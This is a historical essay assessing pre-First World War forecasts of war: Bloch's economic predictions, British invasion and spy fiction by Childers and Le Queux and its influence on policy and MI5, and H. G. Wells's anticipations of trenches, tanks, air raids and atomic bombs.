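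His choice of Russia as the country best able to withstand a war looks worst of all. Russia grew all its own food and exported four million tons of grain a year, and Bloch thought it practically invulnerable. It was the first of the great powers to collapse, in 1917, after a bread shortage in the capital helped set off a revolution. The country still had grain but could not get enough of it to the cities. Bloch had warned that mobilisation would disrupt the railways and that even inside Russia it would be hard to move food to the industrial towns, but he did not apply this warning to his conclusion about his own country.

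Bloch also made less important errors. He expected sickness to kill two or three times as many soldiers as weapons did, as in earlier wars, but in the First World War weapons killed far more British, French and German soldiers than sickness did. He told Stead that ammunition would not run out, but by 1915 the main armies were short of shells.

The word "impossible" did the most harm to Bloch's reputation. He explained that he meant a great war could no longer bring victory without national suicide, and he never denied that governments might start one. In 1899 The Spectator noticed that he was using the word in a "somewhat special sense", but a title is too short to explain that sense. In August 1914 a New Zealand newspaper article headlined *"Impossible" War* looked back on thirty years of attempts to prove that war was financially impossible. Readers who remembered only that claim would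 have thought events had refuted Bloch, when trench warfare was about to support his forecast. Eurozine's *Overcoming war* remarks that hardly anyone remembers him now, although Nobel and Carnegie, who also funded peace efforts, are household names.

### How soldiers answered him

At Bloch's request, the Tsar had the Minister of War submit the study to a council of experts. They found some mistakes in its six volumes but thought it so useful that every staff officer should have it. They disagreed strongly with him on one point, the bayonet. Bloch thought it was obsolete, because cold steel had caused only one per cent of German deaths in the war of 1870. General Mikhail Dragomirov, a veteran whom Bloch called a soldier of the old school, insisted that the bayonet would always decide a battle in the end.

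Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander, held a view similar to Dragomirov's. In a 1903 book that Wintjes quotes, Foch wrote that the laurels of victory hang from the points of the enemy's bayonets and that soldiers must take them hand to hand. Other military writers argued that better rifles would not kill many more people, because rapid fire would rattle the soldiers using them. Bloch answered with evidence from a recent civil war in Chile, where each company with modern rifles had put 82 of the enemy out of action, compared with 34 for each company with old ones.

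Bloch reported that officers in several countries accepted most of his facts but rejected his conclusion that war had become impossible. They had an obvious interest in rejecting it, but they were right that armies would still fight and that one side could win. Their refusal to discuss food was harder to defend. Auguste Burdeau, a French minister, appointed a committee of economists to find out how the French would get food in wartime, but the military authorities objected and the government shelved the inquiry. *Imagining Future War* (Echevarria 2007) compares amateurs, including Bloch, with the professional soldiers of the day, and finds that the soldiers did better on the near future and worse on the distant one.

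### Did the stories "fail lamentably"?

In a book on the German war scare, Clarke wrote that future-war writers "failed lamentably" to foresee how the war would be fought. Wintjes quotes the phrase and disputes it. He finds five themes in the stories' general picture of war and thinks the writers were close to the truth on most of them.

The first theme is technology. The fictional armies have magazine rifles, machine guns and searchlights, and the side with more firepower usually wins. At sea, the ship matters more than the admiral, and British sailors work the machines little better than French or Russian ones. The second theme is destruction, much of it in towns, and the third is casualties on the scale of those at Birmingham and Stralsund.

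The fourth theme is "totality", by which Wintjes means that war reaches the whole of society. In Charles Gleig's *When All Men Starve* (1898), the navy fails to protect the shipping routes, bread runs short, and a mob sets fire to Buckingham Palace. The last theme is political change, as empires break up and dynasties fall, including the Romanovs in Tracy. Wintjes thinks the writers' forecasts succeeded with one important exception, the length of the war.

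He argues convincingly that these writers did not expect a gentlemanly war. But part of his evidence is that the stories fit the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 and what officers expected at the time. That shows the writers were well informed, but it doesn't show they were right about 1914. When he compares the stories with the First World War, he says the match is close "at least in its initial stages". He also argues from examples without counting how many stories have each theme, and a few of his themes are loose enough to fit most large wars. The empire that falls in the warning stories is usually the British one, which survived.

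Clarke asked a narrower question, how armies would fight, and the famous stories do badly on it. Tracy wrote the attack at Stralsund, but he also wrote a bayonet charge into the surf by volunteers at Worthing and a cavalry raid that captures an emperor. The war's length is also a larger exception than Wintjes allows. Britain brought in conscription in the second year, and in the winter of the third, hunger in Germany became severe and the Russian monarchy fell. A writer who ends the war within a year leaves out most of what made it different from the war of 1870.

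### The short-war illusion

The old excuse for the writers who expected a quick war is that the leaders of 1914 expected one too. In the 1970s Lancelot Farrar popularised the term "short-war illusion" for this belief. Other scholars added that a "cult of the offensive", a faith in attack, had made a quick war seem possible. Their evidence was largely soldiers' writings about seizing the initiative and winning decisive battles.

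Morgan-Owen answers that wanting to attack first is not the same as expecting to win soon. Foch praised the attack but also wrote that modern wars would absorb all of a nation's resources. Joseph Joffre, the French commander, attacked in August 1914 to hold German troops in the west while the Russians advanced in the east, and he was not counting on a single battle to finish the war. The British government began to raise a mass army that could not be ready until 1915, and hardly any politicians objected. Even the phrase "over by Christmas" spread as a reproach to men who had not yet enlisted.

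Morgan-Owen reports that some people in France and Russia did expect Britain's entry to end the war within four months, by cutting off German trade. Like Bloch, they underestimated how long an economy can withstand such pressure. Alfred von Schlieffen, a former chief of the German General Staff, had made a similar argument in 1909. He wrote that a modern nation could not survive a long stoppage of trade and industry, and concluded that its army must win fast. Bloch had started from much the same economic premise but concluded that nobody should fight at all.

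The older view persists. Jean-Jacques Becker, a historian of French opinion in 1914 whom Morgan-Owen quotes, wrote that all the future belligerents planned for a rapid war decided by one or two battles. Morgan-Owen disagrees less about the plans than about what the planners expected. The stories depict the kind of war that was planned but leave out the fear of a long war behind the plans.

### The two forecasts against the war

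| Feature | What happened | *The Great War of 189–* | Bloch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A murder in the Balkans; alliances drew in the powers within about six weeks | An attack on a Balkan prince; a similar chain in about four weeks | Says little about causes; expects no war until a harvest is in |
| Sides | Britain, France and Russia against Germany and Austria-Hungary; Italy joined Britain's side in 1915 | Britain on the side of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy | France and Russia against Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy |
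| Length | Four years and three and a half months | A series of quick campaigns | Two years or more |
| Western Front | Trench deadlock from late 1914 to March 1918 | The Germans march on Paris, the French win a great battle, and fighting stops | Trench deadlock, after which attacks cease |
| Sea and food | Submarines sank 6,394 ships; blockade brought hunger to Germany | Fleet battles and landings | Cruisers disrupt trade; hunger decides the war |
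| Aircraft | Airships and aeroplanes bombed British towns | A Russian airship bombs Varna | No part in the main argument |
| Paying for it | States borrowed and printed money for four years | Hardly a concern | States run out of money and food |
| Upheaval | Four empires fell, Russia's first | Battles settle the war | Revolution, with Russia the safest |

Bloch foresaw trenches, hunger and revolutions, none of which shapes the war in the story. He reached these predictions by estimating quantities at every step, such as how many bullets would land on a stretch of ground or how many days' bread a country had. Colomb and his co-authors knew about the same rifle, and the emperor in their story gives a good lecture on it, but they never worked out how many horsemen would reach the French squares at Machault.

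Their strength was showing how governments can end up in a great war they do not want. Bloch's hope for peace depended on nations weighing the cost, and he told Stead that no nation willingly commits suicide. In the story's telegrams from Sofia, Constantinople and Berlin, nobody has to weigh that cost. Austria takes a city as a precaution, and Russia takes another as a guarantee. The German emperor then goes to war to keep a treaty, with "a heart full of exceeding heaviness".

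## The Invasion of 1910 and the invasion and spy scares

After 1900 Germany replaced France and Russia as the usual enemy in British future-war stories. Linney (2015), in *Victorian and Edwardian Invasion Literature and Russia*, sorted 135 stories by enemy. Between 1901–1905 and 1906–1910, the number with Germany as the enemy rose from seven to 28, while the number with France fell from ten to one and with Russia from eight to one. The change followed Britain's agreements with France and Russia. Two of the stories about a German enemy became famous, Erskine Childers's *The Riddle of the Sands* (1903) and Le Queux's *The Invasion of 1910* (1906). Both describe a surprise crossing of the North Sea, but Childers worked out much more carefully how an enemy could manage it.

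### Childers's barges

Childers was a clerk in the House of Commons who spent his holidays sailing a small yacht off the Dutch and German coasts. In his novel, two Englishmen sail among the Frisian Islands, a chain of low islands and sandbanks along Germany's North Sea coast, and discover that the Germans are secretly preparing the tidal harbours behind them. The plan is to fill barges with soldiers, tow them out at high water through seven shallow channels, and land them in England before anyone there expects a war.

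Childers took on a narrower problem than Chesney had, that of how an enemy could gather transports for an army when anyone could see into the large ports. He chose a coast that nobody watched, and supplied charts, depths and tides that a reader with a boat could check.

The Admiralty's intelligence officers examined the Frisian coast and concluded that an army could not embark there in secret. The water was too shallow, and the Germans would have needed wharves and sheds on a scale impossible to hide. The area's remoteness concealed the barges, but it also meant there were too few roads and railways to bring up the troops.

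Childers added a postscript to his novel welcoming a new defence committee and a programme for strengthening the navy. Morrison (2025), in *Staging the state of exception*, thinks Childers was hinting that the book had forced the government to act, but agrees with his biographer Leonard Piper that both measures were already on the way. At most, the novel won support for a policy that ministers had already chosen.

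### Le Queux's serial

Lord Northcliffe commissioned *The Invasion of 1910* for his newspaper, the Daily Mail, which serialised it from 14 March to 4 July 1906. The day before it began, The Times carried a full-page advertisement for it, which the historian Brett Holman reproduces on his blog, Airminded. Men dressed as German soldiers paraded through London, and notices in rival papers listed the districts that the enemy would attack in the next morning's instalment.

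The story opens in Fleet Street at dawn on Sunday 2 September, a date that fell on a Sunday in 1906, when Le Queux was writing, but not in 1910. The line from Yarmouth goes dead partway through a report, and a news editor goes to the telephone exchange to ask why. The staff find that every line to the Norfolk and Suffolk coast has failed, along with five cables to Germany and Holland. A motorist rings from Ipswich to say that a man beside a telegraph pole has shot at him. Then the operator at Beccles reports German soldiers pouring into the town, and the next voice on the line is speaking German. In the following chapters, German forces land at points from Essex to the Humber, then shell and occupy London, until a volunteer League of Defenders raises the population against them.

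The book version of *The Invasion of 1910* (Le Queux, 1906) has twenty-one maps and plans, including one of the damage to the City of London and another of the damage to Westminster. Le Queux took the enemy's proclamations almost word for word from those the Germans had issued in the war of 1870, and this was the soundest part of his method. In August 1914 German commanders in Belgium put up similar notices, with threats to hostages and whole villages.

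The campaign itself had a weaker basis. Le Queux wrote in his preface that strategists at first told him such a book was impossible, and that every tactician he consulted rejected the others' suggestions. He took the existing forces, added the strength each side would have by 1910, and argued with his advisers for days until they agreed that an invasion was generally practicable. He said he was not free to name the most senior of them. The campaign narrative gives dates, places and corps numbers, but nothing in it shows how much the experts disagreed.

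Le Queux also drove 10,000 miles in four months, noting landing places, railway connections and telegraph lines between the Thames and the Tyne. All this research went into describing what would happen after the Germans had landed. The crossing depends on the Germans catching the British fleet unawares, in chapters by the naval writer H. W. Wilson. *The Battle of Dorking* has the same weak point.

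The policy demand came from Lord Roberts, who was campaigning with the National Service League to make military training for home defence compulsory. He wrote an introductory letter for the book, and a May 1906 advertisement in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, quotes him recommending it to the House of Lords. In the serial, Londoners under siege regret that the country ignored his scheme. The story annoyed ministers, and the prime minister, Henry Campbell-Bannerman, condemned it in the Commons without having read it. He then apologised to Le Queux by letter for condemning it unread, but repeated that the work might "alarm the more ignorant public at home". Le Queux printed the remark in his preface.

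According to a well-known anecdote, Le Queux and Roberts showed Northcliffe their planned invasion route for the serial, and he objected that the Germans kept to remote villages where the Daily Mail had few readers, so they had to march through the larger towns instead. Morrison repeats the story from Clarke. Melby traces it to a 1951 memoir by the journalist Bernard Falk, who did not explain how he had heard it.

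There is better evidence that Northcliffe used local settings to sell invasion stories. In 1895, when he was still Alfred Harmsworth, he stood for Parliament in Portsmouth, bought a local newspaper and ran "The Siege of Portsmouth" in it until polling day. The story included well-known townspeople, and one front page showed the town hall exploding. He lost the election. The 1906 advertisements used the same method, so the anecdote is plausible, but nobody has shown that he changed this route.

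The sales figure is doubtful too. Books and websites, including Airminded, still report that *The Invasion of 1910* sold a million copies. Melby traces the claim to a 1915 book by Le Queux, and Wintjes also doubts it. Morrison gives 27 editions for the book and 80,000 extra copies for the newspaper, which was already selling more than a million copies a day. Most people who knew the story probably came across it in the newspaper.

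### What Germany was planning

Morgan-Owen writes in *Invasion* (Oxford University Press) that neither Germany nor France seriously planned to land in Britain between 1900 and 1914. The German naval staff had considered an invasion in the late 1890s and dropped the idea, because transports could not safely cross until the German fleet had beaten the British one. By the time of Le Queux's serial, the German army was preparing to send most of its strength through Belgium into France. The German navy expected a close blockade of its coast and hoped to wear down the blockading ships with mines and torpedoes before risking a battle.

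The alarm raised by the warning stories probably did not keep the Germans away. They had given up the idea of invading before either Childers or Le Queux published, and the navy that deterred them already existed.

The Admiralty knew none of this and was losing confidence in its ability to stop a landing. *The Invasion Question* (Morgan-Owen, 2013), a thesis based on naval records, explains why Germany worried the admirals more than France had. Germany had enough merchant ships to carry an army without much disruption to its trade, and its warships were all close by in northern waters. Before radar or effective air patrols, a British fleet could not see beyond the horizon, so German transports might leave port unnoticed.

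By early 1907 the Admiralty was taking seriously the possibility of a surprise landing before any declaration of war, and had begun secret plans to send its newest armoured ships into the North Sea to meet one. That year Admiral Fisher, the head of the navy, told a London audience to "sleep quiet in your beds", though his own staff had concluded that the navy might fail to intercept an invasion force at sea. Their argument was more careful than any in the serial, but they too reasoned from what Germany could do and knew little about what it intended.

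### Three invasion inquiries

The Committee of Imperial Defence, which brought ministers and service chiefs together to advise the government, held three inquiries into invasion between 1903 and 1914. The first finished before Le Queux's serial began. In March 1905 the prime minister, Arthur Balfour, told the Commons that an invasion strong enough to "inflict a fatal blow" was impossible (Hansard, 1905). Roberts set out to refute him in the Lords that July (Hansard, 1905). The serial started eight months later, so it popularised an argument that Roberts was already making.

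Roberts also brought about the second inquiry, which sat in 1907 and 1908 under Herbert Asquith. Asquith, by then prime minister, announced the result in July 1909, according to a newspaper report held by the National Library of New Zealand. He said that as long as Britain kept its naval supremacy, landing the 120,000 to 150,000 men that Roberts feared was "absolutely impracticable".

The committee still wanted a home army able to deal with 70,000 invaders, according to another report in Papers Past. The Spectator (1909) explains that an enemy might try to slip a small force past the navy if the home army were weak, but a stronger army would force the enemy to bring so many ships that the navy would probably catch them. Although the committee had rejected the invasion in Le Queux's book, it also advised keeping up to two divisions of regular soldiers in Britain to guard against a smaller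 one.

The third inquiry had still not produced a public statement by 29 June 1914, the day after the heir to the Austrian throne was killed at Sarajevo. An MP asked Asquith that day for a date, and Hansard (1914) records that another member, Swift MacNeill, then asked which power the government expected to invade.

### The spy committee of 1909

In *The Invasion of 1910*, about a hundred German agents live quietly in London until the landing, when they cut wires and wreck railways. Le Queux raised the number to more than five thousand in *Spies of the Kaiser* (1909). The *Weekly News*, which serialised it, offered readers £10 for accounts of their encounters with spies.

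That March a committee under Richard Haldane, the war minister, began to examine foreign espionage. Its main witness, James Edmonds, ran a War Office section with two staff and a budget of £200 a year, according to The Independent's *Early secret agents*. He described an extensive German organisation, though he admitted that the police had never reported a case. Lord Esher, who sat on the committee, asked him sarcastically whether he was worried about German waiters.

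For the next meeting Edmonds drew up a list of cases. One came from "a well-known novelist", who had nearly run over a cyclist in a lane near Portsmouth. The cyclist had been looking at a map and making notes, and he swore in German. The Independent reports that Le Queux supplied Edmonds with fictional cases prepared for his book. In Morrison's account, which draws on Edmonds's later writings, Le Queux passed on what the newspaper's readers had sent him, and Edmonds used it to fill out a very thin file. In both accounts, the government treated material supplied by a novelist as evidence.

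The committee reported "an extensive system of German espionage", and the Secret Service Bureau opened in October 1909 with two officers. It later became MI5, which works at home, and MI6, which works abroad. In *The establishment of the Secret Service Bureau*, on MI5's website, Andrew writes that most of the spies who persuaded the committee were imaginary, but that Vernon Kell, who ran the home section, went on to find a real network working for German naval intelligence.

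Thomas Boghardt, who studied the German records and whose findings Morrison uses, considers that network poor. Nearly all the Germans living in Britain refused to spy, so the organiser recruited criminals, whose reports were mostly worthless. The real agents wanted information about the navy. Nobody found the army of saboteurs that Le Queux had described, and during the war the home secretary said that enemy spies had not committed one act of sabotage.

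*William Le Queux and Russia*, an essay in a collection on the novelist, argues that his part in founding MI5 is often exaggerated, because the service had several complicated origins. It is right that Britain, in a naval race with Germany, had other reasons to want a counter-espionage office. But Le Queux's influence is easier to document in the founding of MI5 than anywhere else, because his material was in the file.

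### Two divisions kept at home

By 1914 the army planned to send six infantry divisions and a cavalry division to France, which would leave the defence of Britain to the part-time soldiers of the Territorial Force. Winston Churchill, the minister for the navy, compared them to "a mass of cotton wool". According to 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Great Britain)* (2018), the force had not reached its intended strength of 300,000 men.

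On 5 August, the day after Britain declared war, Asquith called ministers and senior soldiers to Downing Street. Roberts, now 81, attended. Sir John French, who was to command in France, listed those present in a memoir quoted in Roads to the Great War's *Why Did the Original BEF Deploy Two Fewer Divisions Than Had Been* (2014). One of the two main subjects was how much of the army to send. Within days the government decided to send four infantry divisions and the cavalry at once and keep two divisions back to guard against a landing and, in some ministers' view, disorder at home. Fewer than 100,000 men crossed in the first force.

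A third of the infantry was therefore missing when the British met the Germans at Mons on 23 August. The 4th Division arrived in time to fight at Le Cateau three days later, and the 6th reached the front in the middle of September. France had more than sixty divisions in the field, so two more British ones would hardly have decided the campaign, though they would have helped the outnumbered men at Mons. In October the cabinet was still discussing invasion, and about 120,000 men were in England ready to meet one. Most of them were half-trained Territorials who could not yet have fought in France, so keeping them at home weakened the army there less than the number suggests.

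This decision can be clearly traced to the 1908 inquiry, which Roberts had asked for and which had advised keeping up to two regular divisions at home. Le Queux's influence on the decision is much less certain.

### How much the fiction had to do with it

Haldane's letters and speeches are the best evidence that public alarm influenced ministers. In July 1908 he told the Commons that there was "not the slightest evidence" of a large German spy network. At the spy committee's first meeting, before Edmonds had produced his list, Haldane thought it "quite clear" that Germans were doing a great deal of reconnaissance. Morrison concludes that the political climate had changed his mind, and quotes a 1909 letter to Balfour in which Haldane called the stories of German plots reaching the War Office "almost always ridiculous". Haldane still worried about the stories, because a frightened public might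 not let him send the army overseas and because they made it harder to improve relations with Germany. But in the letter he blames Roberts's speeches and does not mention Le Queux.

Other evidence suggests that readers took the fiction more lightly. In February 1907, seven months after the serial ended, The Spectator (1907) complained that the country was "less alive now than ever" to the danger of a surprise invasion. The magazine supported compulsory training, so it had a motive to call the public complacent, but it would hardly have written this during a panic. In P. G. Wodehouse's *The Swoop!* (1909), nine armies invade England at once and there is barely room for them all. In July 1909 the Lords rejected Roberts's training bill by 123 votes to 103. The Spectator's *Universal Military Training* (1909) called the result a triumph for the bill's supporters because both party leaderships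 had opposed it.

Historians used to explain the invasion question as domestic politics. Maavara (2019), a review of Morgan-Owen's book *The Fear of Invasion*, sums up more than sixty years of work that treated the threat as a "bogey" that army officers used to get bigger budgets and conscriptionists used to get recruits. Morgan-Owen accepts that there was intrigue, but the naval papers he cites show admirals secretly planning against a landing they believed possible. They had nothing to gain by exaggerating the threat in secret plans, and Fisher was telling the public not to worry.

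Those papers show that the professionals had their own reasons for fear, but they don't rule out newspaper influence. Melby (2017), reviewing the same book, regrets that it says so little about public pressure, which Morgan-Owen mentions at the start and then leaves aside. Most likely, the admirals worried about German shipping and the limits of scouting, Roberts forced the question onto the government's agenda, and Le Queux gave Roberts's case a mass audience. Only the spy file contains direct proof of Le Queux's influence.

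### The price of preparing for the wrong war

Guarding against invasion constrained the navy more than the army. The navy's planners wanted to use the fleet more aggressively, but the need to stop even a small landing kept pulling ships back to the east coast. Late in 1913 one official wrote that the government must be persuaded to relieve the main force of the navy from "minor defensive operations on the coast". That did not happen before the war. Melby notes Morgan-Owen's conclusion that the navy, Britain's chief military asset, began the war in a defensive role.

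The spy scare led to a stricter secrecy law. Edmonds had given the 1909 committee a draft bill to strengthen the Official Secrets Act, and Parliament passed a new Act in 1911 without debate. It allowed a court to convict someone of spying from the circumstances of the case or his "known character", without proof of a particular harmful act, and it extended the list of prohibited places to railways, roads and waterworks. Kell's officers could be unscrupulous. When they had no evidence against a suspected agent, William Klare, they arranged for someone to offer him a secret report on torpedoes in a Portsmouth barber's shop. The barber got £30 to help and keep quiet, and the police arrested Klare with the report.

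Francis Hirst, a Liberal journalist, attacked such scares in *The Six Panics* (1913), complaining of "the abominable waste of public money in which a successful panic always ends" (extract in *Monographs*, an online book list). His book was about spending, but ministers' attention was also limited. According to an official British history on ibiblio, invasion was widely discussed in government in the early twentieth century, while the defence of merchant shipping received little attention outside the Admiralty. Those ships brought in much of Britain's food. In July 1914 Arthur Conan Doyle's story "Danger!" described submarines sinking them, and by the spring of 1917 German submarines were sinking merchant ships faster than shipyards could replace them.

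## H. G. Wells on tanks, air war and atomic bombs

H. G. Wells, an English novelist who had trained as a biologist, wrote about the next great war four times before it came. He did so in a book of essays, *Anticipations* (1901), and in three works of fiction, *The Land Ironclads* (1903), *The War in the Air* (1908) and *The World Set Free* (1914). Together, these works describe trench warfare, tanks, the bombing of cities and atomic bombs. Admirers have called him a prophet ever since, but they seldom mention his bad guesses, some of which appear within a few pages of the good ones.

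Chesney and Le Queux wanted a bigger army, while Wells wanted engineers and scientists to take over from kings, politicians and gentleman officers, and eventually to run a single world state.

### Trenches in an essay of 1901

Wells deliberately avoided fiction in *Anticipations*. He explained in a footnote to the second edition (1902) that a story has to be definite, so its author cannot leave alternatives open, and that keeping up the illusion leaves little room for the reasoning. A bibliographer had told him of more than a hundred stories of the future, including "Battles of Dorking", and he thought many of them were really polemics or warnings.

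Wells also distrusted extending a trend. London's population had grown sevenfold in a century, and he had once assumed that it would do so again and fill giant tenements. He then reasoned that transport had made cities large, so faster transport would let people spread out, which they later did.

He treated war in the same way, beginning with the rifle, as Bloch had. Two good marksmen with smokeless powder and cover could stop any troops they could see within a mile. Attackers would have to dig and creep forward at night, so both sides would hold a thin line along the whole frontier, with more trenches behind it. They would send up balloons to find targets for their long-range guns, and each side would try to destroy the other's balloons. The side that won control of the air could see everything, and the enemy's line would eventually give way.

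| Forecast in *Anticipations* | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Trenches several lines deep along a whole frontier | The Western Front from late 1914 | Right |
| A few thousand marksmen might hold that frontier | Millions of men held it | Wrong |
| The commander sits far behind the line at a telephone exchange | Generals did command largely by telephone | Right |
| The whole population works for the war, and the state takes over industry | Largely so in all the main powers | Right |
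| Observers in the air direct the big guns | Balloons and aeroplanes both did this | Right |
| An aeroplane flies successfully "very probably before 1950" | The Wright brothers flew in December 1903 | Far too cautious |
| Command of the air leads to collapse on the ground | Neither side won the war this way | Wrong |
| A war between two navies lasts a week or so | It lasted four years | Wrong |
| Landings from the sea become much easier | The Allies landed at Gallipoli in 1915 and had to withdraw | Wrong |

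Dividing the chapter into different claims would change the score, but the errors would still include the war's length. Wells first presents the trench deadlock as the probable opening of a war between well-prepared neighbours. Later in the chapter he calls it "theoretical" and decides that two equal sides will never meet in practice. He expects the better-educated nation to attack when it knows it can win, and to strike repeatedly until the other collapses. He therefore partly took back his best forecast of 1914. A long draw between equals did not fit his belief that war would reward the nation with the most engineers.

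### Two machines he could not picture

Wells wrote that his imagination refused to see a submarine doing anything but "suffocate its crew and founder at sea". He expected the crew to breathe foul air, hardly see out, and have as much chance of a vital hit with a torpedo as a blindfolded man firing a revolver at a charging elephant, while surface ships hunted them with searchlights, nets and rams. He also thought people greatly exaggerated the danger to merchant shipping, because a raider would need coal and the telegraph would give it away. The Allies did hunt down most of Germany's surface raiders within months. But in September 1914 one German submarine sank three British cruisers in a single morning, and submarines, which he had dismissed, did most of the damage to merchant shipping.

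His objections fitted the submarines of 1901 fairly well, but he wrongly assumed that they would not improve. He made no such assumption about the rifle, which he expected to gain telescopic sights and automatic fire.

Wells treated the armoured fighting vehicle similarly. In another footnote he wrote that his reasoning inclined him towards "a sort of land ironclad", but that he could picture only smashed wheels, hidden men rushing the machines, and crews shot as they ran. He also wrote that he detested such slow, defensive methods and believed the faster side would always win. In both cases he treated his failure to picture a machine working as evidence that it would not work, though he knew his analysis of the land ironclad suggested that it would.

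### The land ironclads and the first tanks

Two years later, Wells followed the analysis with a story, *The Land Ironclads* (1903). It begins with a lieutenant and a war correspondent watching an enemy trench where nothing is happening. "It's Bloch," says the lieutenant, and the correspondent calls the game a draw. The defenders are countrymen who ride and shoot well, and they despise the invaders as soft townsmen.

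Keller and Miller describe the battle in *Commanding the Land Ironclads*. Before dawn, searchlights dazzle the defenders, and about fifteen machines, each 80 to 100 feet long, advance on a three-mile front. They run on big wheels fitted with pedrails, hinged feet that the inventor Bramah Diplock had devised in 1899 for farm vehicles. The machines cross the trench at an angle and then turn broadside, so that all the riflemen on one side can fire along it. Each rifleman moves a knob until cross-hairs cover a man in a projected image, then presses a button to fire. The defending gunners have never planned to shell their own trenches, and by the time they have turned their guns, the machines are coming round the flank. Cyclists collect the prisoners. By one in the afternoon the defending army has lost, having disabled one machine.

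The British army first used tanks on 15 September 1916, in the third month of the Battle of the Somme. It had 49, of which 32 reached their starting points and only nine got ahead of the infantry. They helped to capture the village of Flers and push the front forward a mile or more, but the German line held and the battle went on for another two months. Frederick Palmer, an American war correspondent, described Germans swarming over a tank, firing into its joints and bombing it without effect. Wells had pictured almost the same scene in 1901, except that in his version the attack on the tank succeeded.

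At Cambrai, on 20 November 1917, the British massed 476 tanks and attacked without the usual long bombardment. They advanced up to five miles in a day, farther than they had in months of fighting elsewhere. But by nightfall 179 tanks were out of action, more from breaking down or getting stuck in ditches than from German guns. Ten days later a German counterattack retook much of the ground.

Wells was right that armour could carry men across ground swept by rifle fire, and right about the value of surprise, but he made tank warfare look too easy. After the battle, his engineers stand about in blue pyjamas, drinking coffee. Real crews worked in fierce heat and engine fumes that made some of them pass out, much as he had said submariners would. His story ends with the captured officers still discussing how to stop the machines, whereas the Germans had fourteen months between Flers and Cambrai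 to prepare, and used wider trenches, armour-piercing bullets and field guns close to the front. Keller and Miller conclude that tanks could always break into a trench system, often with heavy losses, but could not win the war.

Wells kept changing his mind. In 1916 he wrote that tanks had removed the last technical obstacle to a decisive victory. In 1927 he thought that a mass tank attack was as out of date as a cavalry charge, and that scientists could find ways to stop one "in a month or so". In 1940 German tanks reached the Channel coast in ten days.

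### What the army owed to Wells

According to King's College London's *The birth of the tank*, Winston Churchill, then minister for the navy, set up a committee in February 1915 to develop Wells's idea of a "landship". Churchill himself gave Wells less credit when he testified to the Royal Commission on Awards to Inventors, which met in October 1919 to decide who had invented the tank and, as The Tank Museum's *The Tritton Collection* explains, to share out money in proportion. According to the cable report *Who Invented the Tank?* in Papers Past, he said that Wells had dealt with the subject but that nobody could say any one person had invented the weapon. In another Papers Past report, he says that Wells had visualised such machines years before, and that Ernest Swinton, an army engineer, was the first to see what place they could have in modern war. He also recalled a dinner party at the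 Duke of Westminster's where a guest's chance use of the word "landship" fired people's imagination.

The Spectator (1919) reported that the commission gave £15,000 of its £18,000 to William Tritton and Major Wilson, who had designed the machine. Swinton got £1,000 and Wells got no money. The commission gave Churchill the main credit for turning the general idea into something practical. Since it was rewarding work on a real weapon, we can infer little from Wells's absence from the list about whether anyone had read him. Churchill's evidence shows he knew that Wells had the idea first, though he did not say that he got it from the story.

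Judging by the engineering, Wells's share in inventing the tank seems small. His machines depend on pedrails. The British tried a pedrail vehicle in about 1915 but rejected it because of its weight, and the tank ran instead on caterpillar tracks, which Swinton had seen on tractors. The general idea was not Wells's either. Tanks Encyclopedia's *Corry's Land Ironclad* notes that James Cowen had proposed an armoured land vehicle half a century earlier, and that armoured traction engines had gone to the war in South Africa shortly before the story appeared. At most, Wells made the idea familiar to people who later had to decide whether to fund it.

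The quarrel went on for decades. The archive catalogue AIM25 lists papers from a libel action that Swinton brought against Wells in 1941 over the origin of the tank, and Keller and Miller describe the litigation as unsuccessful for Wells. The next year he wrote that tanks had evolved and that nobody had really invented them. Churchill had told the commission much the same in 1919.

### Airships over New York and London

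By 1908 Zeppelins and aeroplanes were flying, and Wells no longer wrote about flight as something that might arrive by 1950. In *The War in the Air*, Germany secretly builds a fleet of airships and sends it across the Atlantic before the United States can prepare. The airships destroy the American naval fleet and bomb New York until the city surrenders. But they carry too few men to hold the city, so the fighting resumes and the Germans burn it. In the first air battle, American airmen attack the German airships in a gale above the burning city.

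Other countries turn out to have air fleets too. All of them can destroy cities, but none can occupy one or protect its own, so nobody can win or stop fighting. Credit and trade fail, famine and plague follow, and the last chapter before the epilogue is titled "The Great Collapse".

German airships began raiding Britain in January 1915 and killed about 560 people there during the war. Aeroplanes, which took over most of the raiding in 1917, killed about 860. The worst raid killed 162 people in London on 13 June 1917. Deaths from all the raids come to less than a tenth of the British dead on the first day of the Somme. From the autumn of 1916 British pilots had bullets that could set an airship's hydrogen alight, and losses soon made airships a poor way to attack London.

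His point about occupation was a good one, and the raids did not bring Britain near surrender. He overrated what a few tons of bombs could do, and he underrated the people underneath, who mostly went back to work. Bloch had made a similar mistake about economies. (A defender could say that Wells was thirty years early, since bombing killed about 60,000 people in Britain in the Second World War and several hundred thousand in Germany. Yet both countries went on making weapons through the bombing.)

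*The War in the Air* is a warning story, but the air raids of two wars tested its account of how quickly bombing breaks a society.

### A bomb that burns for weeks

Wells wrote *The World Set Free*, the last of his four pre-war forecasts, in 1913. He acknowledges that long passages come from a book on radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy, who had explained how much energy radioactive atoms held. In the novel, a scientist learns to release this energy in 1933. Cheap atomic engines put huge numbers of people out of work, and in the 1950s airmen drop atomic bombs by hand in a war that destroys most of the world's great cities. The surviving rulers then set up a world government.

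The bomb contains an invented element, Carolinum, which gives off half its energy in seventeen days, then half of what remains in the next seventeen, and so on, so the bomb explodes continuously. Ptak (2018) quotes the passage in which nobody can approach or control it until it has nearly burnt out, while it throws radioactive rock and mud out of a growing crater. Wells's bomb runs on ordinary radioactive decay, speeded up, whereas real atomic bombs release their energy in about a millionth of a second through a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off others.

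Even so, the novel is remarkable for 1914, when aeroplanes were made of wood and cloth and physicists did not know that the neutron existed. Wells foresaw that one aeroplane could destroy a city. He was also nearly right about the date of the first step, the discovery of artificial radioactivity, which Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie announced early in 1934. But the United States used the bomb in 1945, about a decade before his war begins, and world government has not followed.

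### Machines too late, consequences too early

Wells began with a problem that soldiers could not solve, such as how to cross a field under rifle fire, or with an industrial trend such as cheaper power. He looked for a machine in the work engineers and scientists were already doing, then asked what it would do to armies, jobs and governments. This is a good way to find the right weapon because the problem rules out most answers. A machine that carries men over broken ground under fire needs armour, an engine and something better than ordinary wheels. Cowen, Swinton and others reached similar answers without needing Wells.

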